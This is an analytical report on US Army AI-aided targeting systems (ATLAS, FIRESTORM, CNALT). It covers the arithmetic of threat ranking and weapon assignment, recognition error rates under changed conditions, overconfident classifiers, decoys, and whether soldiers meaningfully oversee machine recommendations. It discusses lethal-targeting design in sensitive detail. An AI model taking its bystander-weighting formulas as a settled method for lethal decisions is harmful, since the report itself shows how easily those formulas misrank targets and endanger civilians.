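On October 28, 2020, the Army showed ATLAS to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. Engineers had combined target-recognition software with a touchscreen and a 50 mm cannon in an uncrewed turret. For safety, the operator sat in a second vehicle, connected by cables. The defence news site C4ISRNET and Breaking Defense (2020), whose reporter tried the controls, describe the same sequence:

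1. An infrared sensor on top of the turret rotates continuously and scans the surroundings.
2. Detection software searches the images for patterns that look like possible targets.
3. A still picture of each detection appears in a column on the left of the touchscreen. The main part of the screen shows what the gun is pointing at.
4. The soldier touches a picture, and the turret turns until the gun points at the centre of that object.
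5. The fire-control system recommends ammunition and a firing mode, such as a single shot or a burst. When the reporter touched a dummy infantry target, it chose a burst of explosive shells. For a vehicle, it recommended one armour-piercing round.
6. The soldier approves the recommendation and pulls the trigger, adjusts the settings, or disengages.

This version recommended a weapon but did not rank the threats. An algorithm to show which targets were most dangerous was still a planned upgrade, so soldiers decided which picture to touch first. The software was also not meant to judge hostility. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), the Army engineer Don Reago said it might report a person who appeared to be carrying a weapon, and the soldier would have to work out what that meant. Crews could also add objects to the list, delete them or switch the system off.

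The gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a hand switch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that someone could easily remove the approval step later. The same is true of almost any gun that a computer can aim. The switch is good evidence of what the Army intended in 2019, but it does not limit what a later version could do.

### Three targets in the time of one

The Army's main claim for ATLAS is that crews can engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. This claim appears in the caption to an Army video, Thompson's *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (2020). A video at the Aberdeen demonstration made the same claim, but officials there would not say how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew.

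The Army set the threefold goal before the prototype existed. In February 2019 it asked companies for technology that could find and engage targets "at least [three times] faster" than crews do by hand, according to Inside Defense. By the time of the demonstration, 44 soldiers had tried the system, mostly on a virtual-reality copy of the controls. None had fired live ammunition, and the Army mainly wanted their opinions of the interface. It has not published a comparison of the times and errors of ATLAS crews and ordinary crews on the same task, so the "three targets" slogan only restates a design goal.

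The tank gunnery exercise described earlier allows about 14 seconds per target, so the goal of a threefold gain in speed would leave less than five. Software might reduce the time for searching, turning the turret and choosing ammunition almost to nothing, but the soldier still has to identify the object and decide whether to shoot. If those two steps take 4 of the 14 seconds, automating everything else makes the crew at most 3.5 times as fast, and if they take 7 seconds, at most twice as fast. To go any faster, the crew would have to spend less time identifying the object and deciding whether to shoot.

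In laboratory tests, soldiers also easily lost track of where they had been searching when they selected a picture, because their view swung to the new object, according to Snyder (2021), in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities*. A count of engagements would not show this problem. The engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position, and soldiers tried it extensively in the next round of tests.

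### What became of ATLAS

The most realistic public trial took place in November 2022 at Fort Irwin, California. *Connectivity, data management drive future warfighting advantages* (Thompson, 2022) reports that soldiers from the 1st Battalion, 7th Cavalry Regiment manoeuvred with ATLAS during a large experiment called Project Convergence 22. Photographs in The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* show the sensor on an Abrams turret, along with laser equipment for simulating hits.

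A mock battle is a harder test than a firing range because the opponents move and hide. The official caption in DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023) reports only that ATLAS "demonstrated a wide range of" abilities to find, track and report targets. More than 350 analysts and observers helped collect data at the wider experiment, so the Army probably has useful results but has not published them.

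Public reports of ATLAS trials seem to end there, but work on its main component, aided target recognition, has continued. Mathew Wilson, who leads an Army project to put the technology on small drones, said in August 2025 that it "has not yet been fielded" (Lafontaine, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, 2025). That November, the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training software to recognize old vehicles on a firing range (Breaking Defense, *‘That’s a tank’*, 2025). The software identified one target, and the division's commander hoped it would later distinguish between several.

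The manufacturer BAE Systems then planned to try its own target-recognition software on Bradleys and armoured carriers, although the Army had not contracted for it. In Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), a company executive said that soldiers with such help always beat soldiers without it, but gave no figures.

The Army's next vehicles are supposed to include these functions from the start. The XM30 will have target recognition to help its two operators, according to Popular Science's *The Army’s next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition*. Software on the new Abrams should help crews identify and rank the most serious threats, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *M1E3 main battle tank modernization will use artificial intelligence (AI)*. That would add the ranking step that the 2020 prototype lacked. The Army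 has not explained how the ranking will work.

### FIRESTORM and the choice of weapon across a force

ATLAS recommends ammunition for one gun. Another Army program, FIRESTORM, recommends which weapon in a whole force should attack a target. The Army tried it at the first Project Convergence, in the Arizona desert in September 2020.

In one demonstration, satellites photographed the area and a program called Prometheus picked out a target, which then appeared on a shared digital map. FIRESTORM weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and the number of other threats, and recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice with a few clicks and the cannon fired, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). FIRESTORM also prevents two units from accidentally firing at the same target, which staff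 would otherwise have to sort out by phone.

Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes what appears to be the same demonstration but reports that FIRESTORM identified the target, an air defence weapon, as well as prioritising it. In both accounts, software found the target and chose a weapon before a commander decided whether to strike.

The Army's claims about speed vary:

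| Source | Before | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| AFCEA | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |
| CSIS | About 14 minutes | "Seconds" |

The second row comes from AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), an article by a military communications association. The third comes from CSIS's *Project Convergence*, a think-tank discussion, and refers to a follow-up experiment in 2021. The figures are not all directly comparable, because C4ISRNET's ends when a weapon receives its orders, whereas the 14 minutes in the CSIS discussion end when rounds land on the target. A large gain in speed is still plausible, because the software replaced phone calls and manual transfers between computer systems. But the software depended on the network, and the demonstration for Army leaders included "multiple misfires along the way", according to Roque's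 *Lessons learned*.

FIRESTORM's manager, Ketula Patel, told AFCEA that a crucial benefit was choosing the best weapon instead of any available one. But Patel's team did not yet have data on how much better the choices were, and planned to produce some through simulations in fiscal year 2022.

FIRESTORM's role inside a combat vehicle also changed. At the 2020 experiment it could turn a truck's remotely operated gun towards a target, but a soldier then had to look through the sight and fire, according to Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020). A year later Patel said a tank commander, not FIRESTORM, would handle direct fire, meaning shots at targets the crew can see, partly to avoid hitting friendly troops. FIRESTORM would find outside help if a platoon faced too many targets at once. This division of labour is sensible because a crew under attack may know things about its surroundings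 that are missing from a distant database.

### Threat evaluation

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to allocate limited resources, split the problem into threat evaluation, which ranks the targets, and weapon assignment, which matches weapons to them. Much of the theory comes from air defence. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes threat evaluation as a combination of capability and intent. Capability is the damage a target could do, and software estimates intent from clues such as speed and heading.

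Intent is harder to estimate on land than in the air. An unidentified aircraft flying straight at an airbase is suspicious, but a truck driving towards a tank may be following the only road.

A simple version of threat evaluation, with invented numbers, multiplies two estimates:

threat score = probability of being hostile × danger if hostile

Suppose a machine detects two objects. Object A, a possible missile launcher under some trees, has a 0.6 probability of being hostile and a danger rating of 10 out of 10. Object B, an armoured carrier in the open, has a probability of 0.9 and a danger rating of 6. Multiplying probability by danger gives A a score of 6.0 and B a score of 5.4, so the machine ranks A first, even though A is less likely to be hostile.

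That order is reasonable for looking at the objects, since a soldier should quickly check a possible missile launcher, but much worse for shooting at them, because there is a 40 per cent chance that A is not hostile. The two orders are easy to confuse with controls like those of ATLAS, where the touch that gives the soldier a closer view also points the gun.

Small changes can also reverse the ranking. B would come first if A's probability were 0.5 instead of 0.6, or if the person who wrote the danger scale had given armoured carriers a 7.

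### Weapon assignment

Once the threats are in order, the obvious method is to work down the list and give each target the best weapon still available. Naeem and colleagues criticize this approach because it can waste weapons when there are several targets. Suppose two weapons have these invented chances of success:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

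If the machine works down the list, it assigns weapon A to target 1 and leaves weapon B for target 2, for an average of 1.0 successes. Swapping the weapons raises the average to 1.6, although target 1 no longer gets the weapon that suits it best. A soldier who sees only the recommendation for target 1 might reasonably think it is a mistake.

The number of possible plans grows quickly. With ten targets and a choice of five weapons for each, there are almost 10 million. Programs therefore often look for a good plan instead of the best one, and repeat the calculation as targets move or weapons run out.

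They also need a definition of a good plan. Naeem and colleagues describe two aims: protecting as much as possible of what the enemy is attacking, and leaving as few dangerous attackers as possible. Under the first aim, the last missile might be used to defend a field hospital, while under the second it might be fired at a more dangerous target elsewhere. People have to choose between these aims, but a plan that serves either one can be found mathematically.

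### The weight on harm to bystanders

The choice of values matters most when a weapon might hurt people who are not its target. Suppose a program scores each option like this:

score = chance of effect − w × expected harm to bystanders

Expected harm is the average number of bystanders the option would hurt, and w is a weight that someone must choose. In an example with invented numbers, a heavy weapon has a 0.9 chance of stopping the target and an expected harm of 0.5, while a light weapon has a 0.7 chance and an expected harm of 0.05.

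| w | Heavy weapon | Light weapon | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Heavy |
| 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Almost equal |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Light |

The two weapons score equally when 0.9 − 0.5w equals 0.7 − 0.05w, at a w of about 0.44. Below that value, the heavy weapon ranks first. Compared with the light weapon, it adds 0.2 to the chance of success and 0.45 to the expected number of people hurt, so anyone who sets w below 0.44 has judged the added chance of success to be worth the added harm. This is a moral and command decision made before the battle, perhaps by someone who will never see the street where it applies, and the soldier may see only the name of the recommended weapon.

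Commanders already weigh military gain against harm to bystanders, often quickly and without recording how. Writing down w, the weight given to that harm, lets others examine and challenge it. A commander could also raise w before entering a town. But one number cannot reflect everything that should affect the decision, such as whether the target is about to fire on a crowd or is driving away.

Little has been published about who sets such values. The Washington Times (2020) quotes Brigadier General Coffman as saying that coders at the edge of the battlefield could change FIRESTORM "in real time". The article presents this as a way to save money and time, and it may well be. But if those coders can also change the weights, they could change which weapon the system recommends without the commander knowing.

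A later Army program, CNALT, gives the commander a clearer role. It matches attack drones to targets, and in a 2025 demonstration a platoon leader entered the commander's guidance during mission planning. The guidance covered the most valuable target types, engagement areas, probability of kill and ammunition use (Kowal and Rider, 2025, *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats*). This leaves priorities with the officers who answer for the mission. The published list does not mention harm to bystanders, although a commander could account for it by drawing the engagement areas to avoid homes.

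### What a ranked list hides

A ranked list gives the order of objects but not the gaps between their scores. The first might score 6.0 and the second 5.4, or the second might score only 0.3. A high score could also come from a confident identification or from a doubtful one with a large danger value. Public descriptions of the ATLAS screen mention pictures but no measure of confidence. Pictures are better than a bare label because soldiers can judge for themselves, though a distant vehicle in infrared may be only a blurred shape. Adding a probability to each picture would help, but it would give soldiers more to read in a few seconds.

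Objects that the software misses are harder to notice. If there are ten enemy vehicles ahead and the software detects eight, the soldier sees eight pictures and no sign that two are missing. Designers can set the software to show weaker detections, but then it also shows more harmless objects. Being able to add objects by hand helps only if someone is still searching without the software's help. A list of possible targets may also leave out the people standing near them, even though the choice of weapon depends on where those people are.

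The option of not firing is also easy to overlook, because targets are ranked on the assumption that one of them should be attacked. ATLAS lets the soldier break off an engagement, but it does not score holding fire as an alternative to attacking.

Giving "do not fire" a score of zero would not solve this. In the bystander example, the light weapon scores above zero for any w below 14, so the program would recommend firing unless someone had set an extremely high weight. The formula assumes that the target is certainly hostile. If the probability that it is hostile is 0.6, as for object A, and a successful shot would hurt the one person inside, the chance of stopping an enemy falls to 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The expected harm to people who are not enemies rises to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.05, or 0.33. Holding fire then scores higher for any w above about 1.3.

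Waiting can also bring better information, because a second look might raise the probability to 0.95 or lower it to 0.1. But the side that sees and shoots first usually survives a tank battle, so delay can be fatal. A program could list "look again" beside the weapons and give it a score that reflects both the possible gain in information and the danger of delay. Public descriptions of ATLAS and FIRESTORM do not mention such an option.

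### Fixed rules and learned ranking

The formulas above are fixed rules that people write and others can read. The US artillery's command software, AFATDS, began in the mid-1980s as a rules-based system for analysing targets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control*. Patel described FIRESTORM's logic as a decision tree, a series of branching questions that ends in a recommendation.

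Inspectors can check fixed rules before a battle. They can read the value of w, see what the program would recommend in a given case, and trace a bad recommendation to the rule that caused it. This gets harder as rules are added. FIRESTORM had a single decision point in 2020, and its developers planned many more for 2021. Patel said they would have to look at all the factors in the tree to see whether it had given the right recommendation.

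A learned ranking is based on examples instead of a hand-written formula. Engineers collect many situations and the choices experienced soldiers made in them, then train a model until its rankings resemble the soldiers'. The model may pick up useful cues that the soldiers could not have put into words, and it may work better than written rules in situations the rule-writers did not foresee, but it can also reproduce the soldiers' bad habits.

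Such a model may contain no single number that corresponds to w, but testers can estimate an equivalent from its choices. They can give it pairs of options, gradually increase the harm from one, and record when its choice changes. If it switches at the same point as a formula with w set to 0.44, its effective w for bystanders in those cases is 0.44. That value might differ at night or in a crowded market, and no test can cover every scene.

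Readable rules also have a limit, because their inputs often come from learned software. An inspector can see exactly how a target with a 0.6 probability of being hostile came first on the list, but it is much harder to find out why the recognition software produced 0.6 instead of 0.3.

For that reason, a mixed design seems the most defensible. Learned software would estimate what an object is, while commanders would set the danger scale and the weight on bystanders as numbers that others can check. Even with correct rules, a wrong estimate would still produce a wrong ranking. If the software gave a farm vehicle a 0.9 probability of being a missile launcher, the formula would put it at the top of the list.

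## How often does machine target recognition go wrong, and why?

In public tests, target-recognition software often gets more than 95 per cent of vehicles right under the conditions it was trained in. In new scenery, in snow or from a new angle, similar software has scored below a third. The tests used different tasks and measures, so they can't be combined into a single error rate, but nearly all show a large drop when conditions change.

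### Detection, classification and identification

Detection means noticing an object. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is, such as a tank, a truck or a person. Identification means working out whose it is and whether a soldier may lawfully attack it. Soldiers often use "identify" for both classification and identification, which can make software seem more capable than it is.

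A good enough image can settle the first two questions, but identifying a vehicle as friendly or hostile depends on facts outside the image. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so even a perfect classifier would give a friendly tank and a hostile one the same label. If a fifth of the T-72s in an area were friendly and a crew fired at everything labelled "T-72", a fifth of its targets would be friendly, even though the software had labelled every tank correctly. To avoid this, the crew needs other information, such as the positions of friendly units and what the vehicle has been doing.

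Accuracy figures for aiming can be mistaken for figures for recognition. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reports that AI raised the strike accuracy of small Ukrainian attack drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. These figures measure how often the drones hit what they were aimed at, which may be the wrong object. One Ukrainian pilot in the article accepts AI help with targeting only after a human has identified the threat.

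### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector examines 20,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It finds 95 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That gives 95 true alerts and 199 false ones, so only about one alert in three is correct. False alerts outnumber true ones despite the low error rate because harmless objects are far more common than hostile ones.

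The share of hostile objects is the base rate, and it affects the result as much as the quality of the detector does:

| Situation | Hostile objects in 20,000 | Harmless objects flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 1% | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| Massed attack | 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 | 180 | 91% |
| Quiet area | 10 | 1% | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% |
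| Fewer false flags | 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 100 | 5% | 95 | 995 | 9% |

The first three rows describe the same detector, so a trial on a range full of targets would make its alerts look far more trustworthy than they would be on a quiet patrol. Finding every hostile object in the original example would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, to 100 of 299, or about one in three.

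*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine the system still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a vehicle watching a half-circle with a radius of 2 km would collect about 63 incorrect detections. A soldier who spent two seconds on each would need about two minutes to check them all. Maven mainly analyses images from above, so a sensor on a turret might do better or worse.

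### Tests at a new distance

Much of the public research on infrared recognition uses one set of US military videos, which *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates to 2006. The videos show vehicles driving in circles in the desert, 1 to 5 km from the camera, by day and by night. In *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained a detector on four of the vehicles at 1 to 2.5 km. They measured its mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it gives more false alerts. The detector scored 99.6 at the distances used in training and 37.7 at 3 km.

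Such a large fall in score is surprising, because a vehicle looks only a sixth narrower at 3 km than at 2.5 km. The fall was so large partly because the first score was too high. The test images came from the same one-minute videos as the training images, and a vehicle at 10 mph moves only 15 cm between frames, so the detector was tested on near-copies of its training images.

The errors at 3 km also varied by type of vehicle. The detector found 62 per cent of the T-72 tanks, and 70 per cent of its tank reports were right, compared with only 28 per cent of its pickup reports. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank's size and stronger heat signature made it easier to recognize.

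Older detectors did even worse. In results from 2021 that Safdar and colleagues cite, two standard detectors trained at 4 to 4.5 km scored 96 and 94 at those distances, but 4 and 1 at 5 km. A network designed for moving vehicles scored 95 at 5 km, so the drop was not inevitable, but a method that relies on movement is much less useful for detecting a parked tank.

*The MONET dataset* (2023) reports a significant drop in performance when researchers trained detectors on drone images from one rural setting and tested them on images from another, even with the same thermal sensor. These are all examples of distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and conditions in use that also causes driving software to fail.

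### Recognizing the background instead of the vehicle

Recognition software can score well on a test by using the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by erasing the vehicles from images. The first experiment used a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, which has been a research benchmark for more than 25 years. With everything erased except a 16-pixel border around the edge of each image, a modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Earlier researchers had traced this effect to the ground around each vehicle, which looked the same in the training and test images.

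Shaya then used a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scenery. A network trained on two simple scenes was right on 96.8 per cent of new images from those scenes and 22.8 per cent of images from three more cluttered ones. When Shaya erased everything except a square around the vehicle in both training and test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had contributed to the errors, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost.

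Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. With the same amount of training data, it averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A sensor on a ground vehicle sees its targets from the side and usually from a low angle, so these exact figures do not apply to it, but they are a reason not to train its software mainly on drone images.

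### Do newer models do better?

The clearest progress is in classifying ordinary photographs. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on huge collections of captioned images. With no extra training on military vehicles, the models had to choose among 18 types, so guessing would be right less than 6 per cent of the time. The best older model was right 34.8 per cent of the time and the best newer one 88.5 per cent.

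This is a large improvement, but the task was easier than a soldier's. The photographs came from public sources, and each showed a vehicle from the list, so the test could not measure false alerts on tractors or rocks. One of the newer models was right 81 per cent of the time on clear images, but its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points when simulated rain covered about 80 per cent of the image. It fell by only 22 points when solid bars covered the same amount. Bars leave large pieces of the vehicle visible, while rain breaks up every part of it.

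Extra training can also make a model less accurate in bad weather. When the researchers retrained only the last stage of one model, its accuracy on clear images rose from 56 to 84 per cent. But with simulated snow covering 30 per cent of the image, the retrained model was 43 per cent accurate, compared with 49 per cent for the original. Retraining the whole model raised accuracy on clear images to 93 per cent, and the resulting model was at least as accurate as the original in snow. An army that tested only in good weather could easily miss the partly retrained model's weakness in snow.

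Newer methods have helped less with infrared. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three sets of infrared drone images and tested it on two others. It scored 50.8 mAP on the set that resembled the training data and 25.6 on the other, which a drone had filmed from a much lower height. When the researchers used generative AI to turn colour photographs from the two test sets into artificial infrared images for training, the scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. Training on real infrared images from those sets still gave better results. The method also requires colour photographs of similar scenes in advance, which an army might get from drones.

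For radar, Shaya tried a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both this model and the network pretrained on ordinary photographs did badly in the new scenes, with the radar model scoring lower, at 16.8 per cent. Shaya does not put much weight on which model did better, because an earlier comparison with different training found the opposite.

Newer models are therefore much better at naming a clearly visible vehicle, but these tests don't show that they can work in a new place or with a new sensor. Collecting suitable training data is slow. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Armies often lack the images they most need, such as those of enemy equipment seen from the ground in winter.

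### Confidently wrong

An error does less harm if the software also reports low confidence. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that failed to do this, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90 per cent. This was a rough spoken figure, given without a number of trials, but similar changes of angle also reduced accuracy in Shaya's tests.

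A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it labels 100 objects with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 of the labels should be correct. For the Air Force program, about 25 would have been correct. Overconfidence like this would also distort a threat ranking. An object with a danger rating of 6 and a 0.9 probability of being hostile scores 5.4, but it should score 1.5 if the true probability is 0.25.

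Engineers can adjust a trained model's confidence to better match how often it is right. One common method, temperature scaling, changes the confidence but not the answers. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which engineers choose by checking the model against labelled images. With two possible answers and a constant of 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90 per cent confidence becomes 75 per cent.

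Engineers choose the constant under one set of conditions, and it may not suit others. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested corrections of this kind on software that detects objects in three dimensions. When the researchers degraded the sensor data, the standard methods left confidence scores about as unreliable as they were without correction. Methods that also accounted for how unusual the input looked did better.

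For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife photographs. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several models also helped. But changes that improved calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones. None of the tasks was military, so the results suggest methods worth trying but don't show how much they would help a tank crew.

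### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can cause distribution shift on purpose by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained detectors on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detectors did substantially worse on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Using generative AI to add camouflage to the training images recovered some of the lost performance. An army could do the same before a war, but it would have to guess what the enemy's camouflage will look like.

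Decoys cause the opposite error, leading the system to mistake a harmless object for a target. In an exercise in late 2020, American soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was the intended target, so finding it was a success. In war, firing at a decoy could waste ammunition and reveal where the gun is.

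Decoys also make other alerts less trustworthy. If an enemy adds 100 decoys to the original example and the detector flags 95 of them, the share of correct alerts falls from 32 to 24 per cent. Comparing several kinds of sensor can help, because a decoy then has to resemble a real target on every one. Wrecks can also confuse software unintentionally, as when Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

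### Civilians, the wounded and people who surrender

Civilians may drive vehicles that look military, and soldiers often use civilian ones. In Ukraine, both soldiers and farmers drive pickups, so a correct label of "pickup" would not show which group is using the vehicle. A former army truck might now carry food or refugees, but its shape and heat may be unchanged. The evidence of its new use may be its passengers, its route or a phone call from a village.

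Classifiers can also misidentify vehicles missing from their training data. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will label a tractor as whichever listed vehicle it most resembles, unless the designers include a "none of these" option. In one of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not. Accuracy for those few was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had such images. The network mostly mistook them for types it had been trained on from that angle. Adding many images of enemy tanks to a training set could similarly make the software more likely to label an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as a tank.

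A soldier can also stop being a lawful target while a sensor is watching, by surrendering or becoming too badly wounded to fight. The uniform and body heat stay the same, and there may still be a rifle nearby. A wounded soldier lying on the ground may look much like one lying down to shoot. Software that examines one frame at a time cannot detect that someone has dropped a weapon or stopped moving. Analysing video would help, but the software would still have to interpret behaviour, such as holding up a piece of cardboard, as surrendering Russian soldiers did in the Kharkiv region. None of the recognition studies above tested software on people who were wounded or surrendering, so their accuracy figures cannot justify letting software make this judgement.

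### How do soldiers compare?

A fair assessment has to compare software with soldiers, who also make mistakes. *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article (York, 2024), repeats figures from Bloomberg that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and the Maven software about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The article does not say how many soldiers or images there were, how long the soldiers had, or whether they also looked at snowy images. The figures are good evidence that snow made Maven less accurate, but they do not show how much better soldiers do than Maven in snow.

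Location has a similar effect on software. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. People probably adapt to this change more easily, since they already know what a person looks like in front of trees.

Software has an advantage in speed and attention. In a case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walk into view just before a drone strike. Maven detected the man in less than a second on the same video. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that an early algorithm in Somalia found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But the early algorithms there also flagged so much that analysts soon stopped using them. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026)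 says that algorithms can sort large amounts of data better than people can, though not necessarily more accurately.

The strongest argument for software is that people get tired. Soldiers now watch drone video for extended periods, as Lafontaine describes, and the Army hopes target recognition will reduce their fatigue. Nothing suggests that the soldiers who identified 84 per cent of tanks correctly were exhausted. A crew of two after a night without sleep would probably do worse, and could well do worse than software in familiar conditions. But software errors can spread further, because if every vehicle in a brigade uses the same model, one unfamiliar type of truck can cause errors in all of them on the same day.

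The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps checks Maven's labels against its analysts' judgement every 90 days and sees improvement each time, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. The corps' deputy commander still gave the system a grade of "C" in 2024.

In the original example, the software produced 95 true alerts and 199 false ones. Suppose a soldier reviews them all and is right 84 per cent of the time about both kinds. The soldier would approve about 80 real targets and 32 harmless objects, and reject 15 real targets. Real targets would make up 71 per cent of the approved alerts, compared with 32 per cent of the original ones. This calculation assumes that the soldier's mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, a blurred shape or a good decoy can fool both, and the word "tank" on the screen may influence what the soldier sees.

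## Does a soldier advised by a machine still make the decision?

Armies that keep a human in the loop count on the soldier to catch the machine's mistakes. Their claim that the soldier stays in control rests on four premises:

1. The soldier has time to judge each proposal.
2. The soldier has information that the machine lacks.
3. The soldier is free to disagree.
4. The soldier does disagree when the machine is wrong.

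An army can give soldiers the time, information and freedom to disagree with a machine, but they may still trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Under-trust, also called algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice.

### How much the soldier's check is worth

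Suppose a machine gives a wrong recommendation in 5 per cent of cases, and a soldier reviews every recommendation. If the soldier accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones, 0.5 per cent of all cases end in a wrong decision (0.05 × 0.10). If the soldier accepts 60 per cent of them, the figure rises to 3 per cent, which is six times as many.

When a machine wrongly labels images as tanks, a soldier who would mistake 10 per cent of them for tanks without the labels might mistake 60 per cent after seeing the word "tank" beside each one. Multiplying the machine's error rate by the soldier's usual error rate gives the rate at which both are wrong only if they make mistakes independently.

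The soldier can also overrule the machine when it is right. If every case has just two possible answers, then

final error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × r

where e is the machine's error rate, a is the share of wrong recommendations the soldier accepts, and r is the share of right ones the soldier rejects. With e at 5 per cent:

| Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
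| 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.25% |
| 60% | 5% | 7.75% |

A soldier who catches nine out of ten of the machine's errors, but also rejects one in 20 of its correct recommendations, does slightly worse than the machine alone. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the soldier mistakenly rejects slightly more recommendations than he or she rightly corrects. This comparison counts all errors equally, though, and an army might reasonably accept more missed targets in return for fewer attacks on friendly troops or civilians.

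### Time to judge

The Army's speed goal for its ATLAS targeting prototype would leave a crew less than five seconds per target. Soldiers may also hurry when nobody has set a deadline. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes an experiment with 36 active-duty American soldiers on a virtual street. A figure walked towards them, and they had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching the windows for civilians.

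In an earlier version of the experiment, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average. The researchers then added a points score and a tiny chance that an enemy would shoot first, and the average fell to 3.3 seconds. They also cut the longest starting distance from 100 to 75 metres, but that alone can hardly explain so large a drop. An approval screen without a countdown would therefore not guarantee a careful review.

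Software can also leave more time for the decision by shortening the work that comes before it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in the American war against Iran, the Maven targeting system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved to think harder about each target or to attack more targets. American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period, so at least some of the time was probably used to attack more of them.

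### Information the machine lacks

When a reporter from Breaking Defense (2020) tried ATLAS, the list of suggested targets included dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles, as well as a real pickup truck. An operator who looks only at the infrared picture of that truck has the same evidence that the software used. Small crews in sealed hulls may often be in this position, since they see outside through the same sensors that feed the recognition software.

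The best-documented case of a crew without an independent source of information comes from air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

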